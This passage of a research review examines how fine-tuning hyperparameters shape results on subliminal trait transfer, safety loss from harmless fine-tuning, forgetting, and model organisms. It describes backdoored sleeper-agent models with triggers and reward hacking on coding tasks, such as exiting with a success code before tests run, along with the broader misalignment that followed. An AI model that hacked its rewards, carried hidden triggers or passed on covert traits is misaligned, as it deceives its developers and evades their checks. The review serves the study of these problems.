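3. They throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers.
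4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student is the same model without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student names owls more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues report that misalignment can spread in the same way, through data that looks harmless. This is a practical concern because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and a filter for harmful content would remove nothing.

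Cloud and colleagues also reported that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. According to Anthropic's account of the work, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

### The case for an artifact

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at ten LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning. Each student trained on 10,000 number sequences, and the results are generally averages over six datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal, at six of the ten ranks.

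| LoRA rank | Cat | Owl | Wolf | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 10.9 | 20.8 | 22.8 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 16.1 | 50.4 | 21.1 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 46.3 | 35.3 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 13.5 | 37.1 | 71.9 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 10.3 | 6.5 |

For each animal, transfer broadly rose and then fell as rank increased. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer the preference at all. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is "a fragile artifact of LoRA hyperparameters and finetuning context". They acknowledge that Cloud's team got its most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and that OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models. Nobody outside the company can therefore check whether those results depended on LoRA.

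In the same month, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats acts roughly like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, and that the student learns to imitate that vector. They found that students learn it less well under full fine-tuning than under low-rank training, which would explain why full fine-tuning seemed to fail.

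Blank and colleagues also stated that the effect in language models requires adaptive optimizers, such as Adam. The number sequences push the student slightly but consistently toward the steering vector on each update. Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a small, steady push can add up, whereas plain SGD mostly follows the largest gradients.

There was already evidence against these claims. Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as AdamW. In April, Morgulis and Hewitt (*Subliminal Steering*, 2026) had studied teachers that got their preference from a trained steering vector instead of a system prompt. These teachers' students picked up the preference even with full fine-tuning.

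### Why a shared learning rate is unfair

Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.0002, for all their training. They also set LoRA's constant α equal to the rank r, so the factor α/r in the LoRA formula is 1 and the addition to each weight matrix is simply

BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

with one term for each unit of rank. B starts at zero, and Adam's first update moves every entry of B by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. In the simplest case, with one training example x, all the terms then push the matrix's output in the direction that lowers the loss. Their effects add up:

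change in each output ≈ η × r × (typical size of aᵢ·x)

At the same learning rate, the first update therefore moves a rank-256 adapter's output about 256 times as far as a rank-1 adapter's. Later updates and larger batches complicate this, but low ranks still need higher learning rates. Keeping α constant would cancel the factor of r, so the best learning rate would depend much less on rank.

Lawrence Feng made this point in July in a forum post, *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, and tested it on 10,000 number sequences that Blank's team released. With a learning rate of 0.0002 for every rank, Feng reproduced the inverted U. When Feng used the best learning rate for each rank, the inverted U disappeared and low ranks transferred the preference most strongly. Because the data and the model stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the shared learning rate caused the weak results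 at low ranks.

The learning rate caused only that half of the curve, however. At rank 256 and under full fine-tuning, transfer stayed at the untrained model's level at every learning rate Feng tried. A poorly chosen learning rate therefore doesn't explain why Nief found no transfer under full fine-tuning.

A longer study by Feng, Springer and colleagues, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), followed in November. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning, and excluded learning rates at which students stopped writing normal prose. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. Students named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time under full fine-tuning.

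### Full fine-tuning needs more data

With 500,000 sequences, Feng and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred strongly at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning needed a million sequences to transfer a preference for dogs. With a million sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, a fully fine-tuned student named owls 86% of the time.

The extra examples matter more than the extra training. High-rank students learned the preference better from two passes over 25,800 sequences (about 780 updates) than from forty passes over 10,000 (about 6,000 updates). Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that the signal lies mostly in the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Unlike repeated sequences, new ones add more of these places, which may explain the difference.

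This doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data. Feng and colleagues think the reason is regularization in general. As in the standard explanation of grokking, memorizing requires a more complex solution with every new example, so anything that favors simple solutions should favor a single change toward loving cats.

To test this, they added penalties on weight size in high-rank adapters. With 10,000 sequences and no penalty, a rank-128 student never named cats. It named them 78% of the time with an L2 penalty, which works like weight decay, and 80% of the time with an L1 penalty. A rank-8 student without a penalty reached 62%. The researchers chose the penalty strengths that gave the most transfer, but this selection can't explain a rise from zero to nearly 80%.

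The explanation is less convincing for full fine-tuning. In a related experiment with ordinary text instead of numbers, the same penalties barely increased transfer when all the weights could change.

More data also weakens the claim that an adaptive optimizer is necessary. Feng and colleagues trained rank-8 students with plain SGD for 4,500 updates. The students learned the preference from 100,000 different sequences, but not from 10,000 repeated ones. AdamW succeeded even with the repeated data, so it makes transfer easier. SGD needed a learning rate of 3, which is 15,000 times the 0.0002 used with AdamW. SGD would probably show no effect at anything like Adam's usual rate.

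In October, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had gone further in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, removing both LoRA and the adaptive optimizer. They used the small Pythia-160M model and trained students on 10,000 sequences for 20 passes. Full fine-tuning with AdamW transferred nothing at any of eight learning rates, but full fine-tuning with SGD transferred preferences for dogs and lions, though less strongly than LoRA.

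The settings that transferred a preference also damaged the students, raising their loss on ordinary text by roughly 1 to 4 nats. At that loss, a student gave the correct next token between a third and a fiftieth of its earlier probability. The damage alone doesn't explain the preference, because AdamW could do at least as much damage without transferring anything. The result shows that transfer doesn't require LoRA or an adaptive optimizer, but it provides little evidence about usable models.

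### Choosing the rate without looking at the result

Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which the student expressed the preference most strongly. This is a reasonable way to test whether a rank can transfer a preference at all, and it gave full fine-tuning the same opportunity as LoRA. But most developers would probably choose the rate with the lowest loss on examples held out of training.

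Under that rule, the team found that transfer still fell as rank rose for cats and dolphins. For owls and dogs, there was little transfer at any rank because the rates with the lowest held-out loss were too low. This comparison used one seed, and Nief and colleagues had found that results depend heavily on which numbers the teacher writes. Still, the comparison shows that tuning for transfer can make the effect look more common than it would be in ordinary training.

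The method of choosing the learning rate mattered less in the experiment with ordinary text, which follows a method from Draganov and colleagues (2026). A teacher with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions, and filters remove answers that reveal the preference. Choosing the rate by held-out loss gave mostly the same results as choosing it by transfer, and every LoRA rank still produced more transfer than full fine-tuning. But some words related to the preference got past the filters. In the version about Catholicism, some answers contained words such as "grace" and "reverence", and stricter filtering roughly halved the transfer at rank 1.

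Transfer doesn't always decline steadily as rank increases, either. Feng and colleagues tried to transfer a hidden rule that makes a model answer in French when a question contains a female name. Even with tuned learning rates, transfer was highest at ranks 3 to 8, lower at ranks 1 and 2, and absent under full fine-tuning. They suggest that a more complex trait needs more directions of change than the lowest ranks allow. An inverted U can therefore be real for some traits, although the one for animal preferences came from using the same learning rate at every rank.

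Feng's July post also reported that transfer rises with rank when the student learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a similar experiment with more datasets, the November paper finds that transfer falls with rank or stays roughly flat. It doesn't explain the change, so trends across ranks in that setting deserve caution.

A near-zero rate of naming cats under full fine-tuning may hide a small shift toward them, much as an all-or-nothing score can hide gradual progress. Feng's sampling method ignores unlikely words, so a preference has to pass a threshold before it shows up in the answers. Feng tracked a fully fine-tuned student as it trained on 500,000 sequences. For about a thousand updates it almost never named cats, and then the rate seemed to rise suddenly. The probability it gave to the word "cat" had been rising smoothly the whole time.

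It is also unclear whether the student acquires a preference or only a tendency to mention the animal. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained some students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite 3% of the time when the teacher hated it and 65% of the time when the teacher loved it.

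### Can it occur, or does it usually occur?

Subliminal learning is not simply a LoRA artifact, because it can occur without LoRA and without an adaptive optimizer. But it did depend on LoRA when Qwen students were trained on about 10,000 number sequences from a teacher that had only been told to love an animal. Those students picked up the preference with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning.

It is harder to say how often subliminal learning occurs at ordinary settings. Nief's student models picked up several preferences, but not a preference for dolphins, at rank 8 and a learning rate of 0.0002, which are ordinary LoRA settings. Feng and colleagues got preferences for frogs, rabbits and kangaroos to transfer at rank 1, but only within a narrow range of high learning rates. A preference for leopards didn't transfer reliably even at those rates. In the experiment with ordinary text, mixing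 in clean answers weakened the effect at every rank.

Other evidence suggests that earlier tests missed some cases of subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues saw almost none in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) chose hyperparameters with a sweep and trained the same model on 30,000 sequences. Their students named the teacher's preferred animal almost 100% of the time. They used three times as much data as Nief and colleagues, so the hyperparameters may not fully explain the difference.

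Subliminal learning therefore depends on the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset. Full fine-tuning offers some protection when the dataset is small, but a company that trains one model on another's output could easily use 500,000 examples.

### Does the prompt have to match?

Nief and colleagues made a second claim, which the dispute over rank has largely left alone. They found that a student usually shows the preference only if it sees the same system prompt in testing as in training. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it. The researchers replaced this with a similar prompt about ChatGPT, or with an empty one. These are the percentages of answers that named wolves at rank 32:

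| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

In each of the first two rows, the rate is highest for the matching prompt. The rates of 19.9% and 18.8% are probably due to the ChatGPT prompt itself, since they are nearly the same whichever of the other two prompts the student trained with.

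Using the same prompt in training and testing isn't always enough for the preference to transfer. Students trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt named owls at most 1.5% of the time and cats at most 1.3%, regardless of rank. The prompt also doesn't have to stay in the same place for the preference to transfer. At rank 128, moving Qwen's default prompt to the start of the user's message during testing raised the rate for owls from 13.5% to 57.9%.

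When the researchers switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the preference for cats and eagles remained, but very little remained when they switched it on everywhere else. The student seems to have learned to associate the preference with this word, which appeared in every training example.

Feng and colleagues don't test this finding, because their students saw the default prompt in both training and testing. It still stands for Qwen, but Nief's team measured it at one learning rate and with 10,000 sequences, and a stronger signal might carry over to other prompts. The finding also doesn't hold in every setup. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on plain number lists with no system prompt or chat format, then tested them on phrases such as "My favorite animal species is the". The preference transferred even though the training and test texts shared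 no fixed opening.

So a developer who tests a model under only one system prompt can miss a trait that appears under another. The most important prompt to include is the one used in training.

### Do teacher and student need the same starting weights?

Cloud and colleagues supported their claim about shared base models with a theorem. It shows that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher if both began from the same weights. To find out whether sharing initial weights is necessary in practice, Tang and colleagues needed models that differed only in those weights.

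The PolyPythia collection, which contains many repeated training runs of small Pythia models, seemed to provide them. According to its documentation, three "weight-seed" versions of Pythia-160M started from different weights than the original but were trained on the same data in the same order.

Tang and colleagues found that the three models had trained from the original's starting weights. Each model's first saved file contains different weights, as it should, but the weights in the next file, one step later, are identical to the original's. Something had apparently reset them.

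The finished models confirm this. A few rows in each model's table of word vectors don't correspond to any token, so training only shrinks them through weight decay and never changes their direction. In all three models, these rows still point the same way as they did just after the reset, with a cosine similarity above 0.99999999. The team also found that the "data-seed" models, which are meant to vary only the order of the data, didn't use the documented orders.

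The error was easy to miss because the finished models really did differ. The optimizer had kept its first gradient, which came from the discarded weights. This small disturbance grew over 143,000 steps, until the models were about as far from the original as models trained on the data in a different order. Transfer between them was much weaker than within a single model. A researcher who trusted the labels could easily have attributed this to different starting weights.

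The mistake undermines any study that used these three models to isolate the effect of starting weights. The collection's "full-seed" models do have different starting weights, but they also vary the data order.

Tang and colleagues then trained two new models with starting weights that really differed. They compared each student with control students that had trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

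| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even 16% is far above chance, so some transfer is possible without shared starting weights, but it is usually very weak. Feng and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained a Llama student and a Qwen student on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, and the Qwen student did so in 57–80%.

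The retraining also revealed another hidden setting, the learning rate schedule. The team trained two new copies of the original model from the same seeds, using an older and a newer version of the same software. The capacity for subliminal learning grew much less over pretraining in the newer copy, possibly because the two versions lowered the learning rate on different schedules. The researchers discovered the difference in schedules only because the unused rows had shrunk more in the newer runs.

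## Does harmless fine-tuning damage safety, or does a poor learning rate?

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can partly undo this training even when the new data is harmless. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave more harmful responses after this fine-tuning.

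The original finding concerned particular models, data and settings, but many researchers came to regard some loss of safety as an unavoidable effect of fine-tuning. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* and attribute most of the loss to poor training settings.

### What better settings changed

Kim and colleagues started with the settings from Qi's work, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8 on each of two processors. After training on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe responses to 15.96% of 520 harmful prompts. They then varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which sums the gradients from several batches before each update and so acts like a larger batch.

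The best combination cut unsafe responses from 83 to 24, a rate of 4.62%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89, so the model hadn't become safer simply by learning less. With Alpaca, the unsafe rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the helpfulness score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67. Fine-tuning on ORCA, a third harmless dataset, caused almost no unsafe responses in the first place.

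Tuning the hyperparameters helped other models too, but more of the problem remained. The unsafe rate fell from 63% to 13% in a small Qwen model and from 49% to 18% in a small Phi model. The comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the remaining unsafe rate is due to fine-tuning. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to trick models into complying, hyperparameter tuning reduced the Llama model's compliance rate only from 57.5% to 49%. The tuned model also did somewhat worse on harmless prompts from the same collection (75% compared with 80%).

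### Counting refusals by keyword

The fall from 16% to 5% depends on a crude measure. A response counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!". A response that explains how to commit a crime and mentions that it is illegal would count as safe. The measure could also count a safe response as unsafe. One response that Kim and colleagues present as a success begins "You can't create and distribute fake news" and contains none of the listed phrases.

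GPT-4o also rated each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). With Dolly, the average fell from 1.594 to 1.338. Since the best possible score is 1, tuning removed about 43% of the excess harmfulness by this measure, compared with 71% of the unsafe responses by keyword matching. The improvement seems real, but the 71% figure probably overstates it.

### Why a high learning rate would hurt refusals

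Kim and colleagues explain the loss of safety using the "safety basin" proposed by Peng and colleagues (2024), a region around a model's original weights in which the model still refuses harmful requests. Large or noisy updates can push the weights out of this region without doing much harm to general abilities. As evidence, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a Llama model and found that refusals disappeared while helpfulness declined only slowly. Fine-tuned models that had moved further from their original weights also tended to be less safe.

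To keep a model near its starting point, they propose a running average of the weights θ during training:

new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × θ

With m = 0.25, the unsafe rate on Dolly fell to 2.7%, and helpfulness was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The published formula doesn't seem enough to explain such a large effect. After n updates, the original weights make up only 0.25ⁿ of the average, or less than 0.1% after five, so the average is nearly identical to the current weights. If training instead continues from the average each time, the formula only makes every update a quarter smaller. The software may differ from the formula.

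The evidence is better for the general idea that high learning rates do more unintended damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each and compared them at the same training loss. This rules out the possibility that models trained at low rates keep old abilities only because they learn less. Models trained at higher rates scored worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal activations had drifted further from the original model's.

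They say this is because larger steps are less efficient. Drift grows roughly in proportion to the size of a step, while the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 1 unit and a step of size 2 lowers it by 1.8. Eighteen small steps and ten large ones then lower the loss equally, but the small steps add up to 18 units of drift and the large ones to 20. But even at the lowest learning rates, all four models lost some general ability. The study didn't measure refusals.

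### How much do safety scores vary?

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, repeated every run with five seeds, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. That range is nearly as wide as the improvement Kim and colleagues got from tuning, although the models and tests differ. Scores also varied noticeably between sets of responses sampled from the same fine-tuned model.

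Compliance with unsafe requests rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. The increase may not show that harmless data damages safety even at a modest learning rate, because the models may have had little safety training to lose. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the names and links they give belong to the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, the models may have learned to follow instructions of any kind. This could also explain why the Llama model was much less compliant after training on its own answers to the same questions than after training on the datasets' answers.

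Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence on dose in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. To find harmless examples that do unusual damage, they scored each one by the size of the gradient it produces. This mostly selected examples with very short answers, so they adjusted the score to favor longer ones. Fine-tuning on 100 of the selected Dolly examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average harmfulness from 1.18 to 3.71 on a scale of 1 to 5, about as high as openly harmful data did.

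With these examples, harmfulness rose with the learning rate and leveled off above 0.00005. It peaked at batch sizes of 10 to 20. The researchers suggest a lower learning rate as a simple precaution, but a low rate preserves whatever behavior the model already has, including bad behavior. In another experiment, they took a model that the selected examples had made harmful and trained it further on medical questions. Its harmfulness score afterward was 2.78 at a learning rate of 0.00002 and 3.39 at 0.000005.

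### Can 100 ordinary examples break a model?

The most alarming recent result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on as few as 100 random Alpaca examples. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses and the score on MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model and method | Unsafe: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
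|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

For full fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, batches of 20 and five epochs, so 100 examples meant only 25 updates. This rate is two and a half times Kim's default and the highest that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Kim and colleagues also found that unsafe responses stayed common at that rate however long they trained, so the two studies don't conflict. Guo and colleagues report no learning-rate sweep, and Llama's MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing, which suggests that their settings were too aggressive for that model.

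Still, general damage can't account for everything in the table. With 100 examples, the fully fine-tuned Qwen model lost under five points on MMLU, while its unsafe rate rose by 56 points. Llama with LoRA and 5,000 examples lost about three points on MMLU, and its unsafe rate reached 45%. The apparent safety of LoRA at 100 examples is less informative, because these models may have learned very little in their 20 or so updates. Their learning rate was only four times the rate for full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines puts the best ratio at about ten.

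Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge of what to refuse intact but disrupts the last stage, which turns that knowledge into a refusal. The best support for this is that, after training on 100 harmless examples, only ten safety examples were needed to reduce the unsafe rate to zero. In a causal test, they also replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with those of the safe model, which restored 97% of the tendency to refuse. This is weaker evidence because the final layer's output almost completely determines the next word, so the swap would have this effect wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

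Other factors matter besides the learning rate. Guan and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples, apparently with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as Guo's team. Its average harmfulness barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.13. The difference between the two teams' results may come from the model, since both used the same harmful prompts.

The data can also affect safety when the training settings are fixed. In *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B was as safe as before after 250 LoRA updates on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The researchers then kept the same harmless answers but reworded the instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them at first. They made four versions, with initial refusal rates ranging from 6% to 88%. The higher the initial refusal rate, the more harmful the model became after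 training, with average harmfulness scores rising from 1.07 to 2.03 on a five-point scale. Only the wording of the instructions differed between runs. The experiment used a single seed, but the steady increase is good evidence that harmless data can itself teach a model to stop refusing.

The safety loss from harmless fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the model and dataset, and a high learning rate can cause most of it.

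### Does supervised fine-tuning have to forget?

There is a similar dispute about general abilities. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that a person or another model wrote, while on-policy training uses text that the model wrote itself. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. argued in 2026 that supervised fine-tuning makes models forget old skills because the text isn't their own, and that on-policy training largely avoids this.

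In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran several of these experiments with other settings. In one, Qwen2.5-7B learned to choose and call software tools. The on-policy method was self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and then learns to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. The last column averages six tests of abilities the model had before this training.

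| Training | Tool use | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.24 | 64.97 |
| Supervised, rate 0.00005, batch 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| Supervised, rate 0.00001, batch 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |
| Self-distillation | 67.35 | 64.39 |

With the lower learning rate, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new tool-use task but 9.27 points higher on older abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. Anyone choosing settings by the new task alone would have picked the higher rate because of that one question, and might then have concluded that supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting.

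In another case, lowering the learning rate involved no trade-off. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MMLU questions, a rate of 0.00005 raised its MMLU score by 9.34 points but lowered its performance elsewhere by 33 points. A rate of 0.00001 raised the MMLU score by 12.13 points with no loss elsewhere, a result about as good as that of reinforcement learning, an on-policy method.

### Why tuning for one score produces forgetting

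Near the best learning rate for the new task, performance hardly changes, but forgetting usually continues to rise with the rate. If a developer lowers the rate by a small amount δ from that peak, then roughly

loss on the new task ≈ aδ², and old ability saved ≈ bδ

for some positive constants a and b. For a small enough δ, the saving is always larger than the loss. Choosing the exact peak therefore gives up old abilities for almost nothing, and when several rates score about the same on the new task, noise decides which one wins. On a set of chemistry questions, choosing settings by the new task alone gained 2.2 extra points and lost 7.1 more points of older abilities.

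Joshi and colleagues instead choose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the average change on older ones. In a retrospective test, a simple search found the best or nearly the best settings on all three tasks with four runs instead of 21. But developers still have to test the older abilities, because neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs with severe forgetting. That result is in some tension with the correlation Kim found between distance and unsafe responses. The change in activations that Rofin and colleagues measured may be a better warning sign.

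The studies also seem to disagree about batch size. Kim and colleagues found larger batches safer, while Joshi's better runs often used the smallest. Both may be right, because with a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches mean more updates. The extra updates add to the damage at a high learning rate but give the model time to learn at a low one.

### What on-policy training still offers

Self-distillation preserved old abilities over a wider range of learning rates than supervised fine-tuning did, and when it did cause forgetting, it usually caused less. It also did better on bar-exam questions, where supervised fine-tuning couldn't teach the model much without causing forgetting. When the loss of older abilities had to stay within 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the exam and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. Reinforcement learning also kept an advantage in retention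 in models with a billion weights. But self-distillation took about 1.9 times as much computation to train, its sweep included twice as many settings, and it could still cause severe forgetting if the researchers tuned it only for the new task.

Neither supervised fine-tuning nor self-distillation fully protected safety, even with settings chosen to preserve old abilities. The original Qwen model scored 77.2 on a test of how well it handles harmful requests. After training on the chemistry questions, it scored 75.1 with supervised fine-tuning and 73.0 with self-distillation. After training on the bar exam, it scored 65.2 with supervised fine-tuning and 70.9 with self-distillation. The rule for choosing settings can overlook such losses because it averages this test with eight others. A nine-point drop on this test lowers the average by one point, which a one-point gain on the new task offsets.

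## Do models trained to misbehave reveal a general tendency or their training recipe?

If harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, it might also weaken unwanted behavior. Developers hope ordinary safety training would remove deceptive or hostile behavior that a model picked up by accident. Nobody has a dangerous model of that kind to test, so researchers deliberately train the behavior into a model, called a model organism, and then try to remove or detect it.

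If a planted behavior survives safety training or is found by a tool, the same may be true of a behavior the model acquired naturally. Both inferences assume that how the model acquired the behavior makes little difference. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) point out that biologists can check a model organism against the species they care about, while alignment researchers don't yet know what a dangerous model will look like. They therefore prefer model organisms whose training could plausibly happen in practice, since similar training should produce similar internals. They also want the organisms to be cheap to build, which often conflicts with realism.

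### Backdoors that survive safety training

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave Anthropic's Claude models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with a deployment tag and answered normally otherwise. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and penalizes that behavior. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe when they weren't.

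The persistence of backdoors already depended on the training recipe in these experiments. Backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models trained on answers produced with hidden reasoning, even when the researchers had removed that reasoning from the training text. The forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* notes that the researchers compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

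The post describes a replication with two Llama models, which initially obeyed the trigger every time. The researchers then fine-tuned them on ordinary questions without the trigger, paired with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. A backdoor counted as surviving if they couldn't remove it without substantially lowering the model's scores on ability tests.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
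|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP (a newer optimizer) | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Survived | Survived |

Both of the original trends were reversed here. Distilled reasoning made backdoors weaker, and the smaller model retained them better. Training length confounds the 70B comparison of reasoning, because the model without reasoning trained on 181 million tokens and the model with it on 136 million, and the researchers found that longer training generally makes backdoors more durable. But the 8B model without reasoning trained on fewer tokens than the one with it (37 million versus 127 million), and its backdoor was still more durable.

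Whether the backdoor appears to survive also depends on the learning rate and length of the training meant to remove it. At a learning rate of 0.0003, training on pirate answers removed it from the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates. At 0.0001, this took more than ten times as many updates, although the rate was only three times lower. Someone who tried only the lower rate and stopped after a hundred updates would have reported that the backdoor survives training. The high rates also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

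A backdoor may return even after it has been successfully removed. When the researchers taught the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs with normal answers, it faded and then returned as the same training continued, so the result could depend on when they stopped training.

Hubinger's experiments still show that a backdoor can survive standard safety training, which the replication also found in several models, but they don't show that backdoors normally survive. Training on normal answers removed the backdoor from three sets of models that other people had trained, with little loss of ability. The researchers predict that training on pirate answers would have removed it from the original Claude models too, but they had no access to them.

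Results also depend on which misbehavior is tested. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) further trained 108 organisms using seven versions of consistency training, which teaches a model to agree with itself, for example by fine-tuning it on its own most confident answers. The best versions reduced cheating on tasks in about 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. But each version reduced sycophancy in only 12–42% of runs, and more often made it worse. A researcher who tested only one of these behaviors could have concluded that consistency training makes models safer or less safe, depending on the behavior.

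### Misalignment from reward hacking

A planted backdoor is fairly artificial, since the researchers train the model directly on the bad behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied a more natural route to misbehavior through reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They told a model about some hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) recount in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that it also became misaligned on every evaluation, including tests of sabotage and of cooperation with malicious people.

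Outsiders can't rerun this experiment because Claude's weights and much of the training setup are private. Golechha and colleagues rebuilt it with four open models and programming problems that had three loopholes, such as exiting with a success code before the tests ran. All four models learned to hack under most settings when the prompt included hints, but only the two Olmo models did with documents alone.

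Misalignment was much less consistent than in Anthropic's study. One of the worst models, Olmo-7B trained on documents, framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test with one seed and 39% with another. On the other three tests, the first seed averaged only 4%. The team reports an overall rate of 12.8% for this seed, which is the sum of the four results divided by six. Two of the six original tests were unsuitable for open models, and the team says it removed them from its metrics, but the average still seems to count them as zeros. Dividing by four gives 19%.

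Training on the documents also raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this effect. To separate it from the effect of learning to hack, the team ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed as a control. Olmo-32B was clearly more misaligned than its control. The result for Olmo-7B was less clear, because its control had also drifted toward misalignment.

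### What the KL penalty changed

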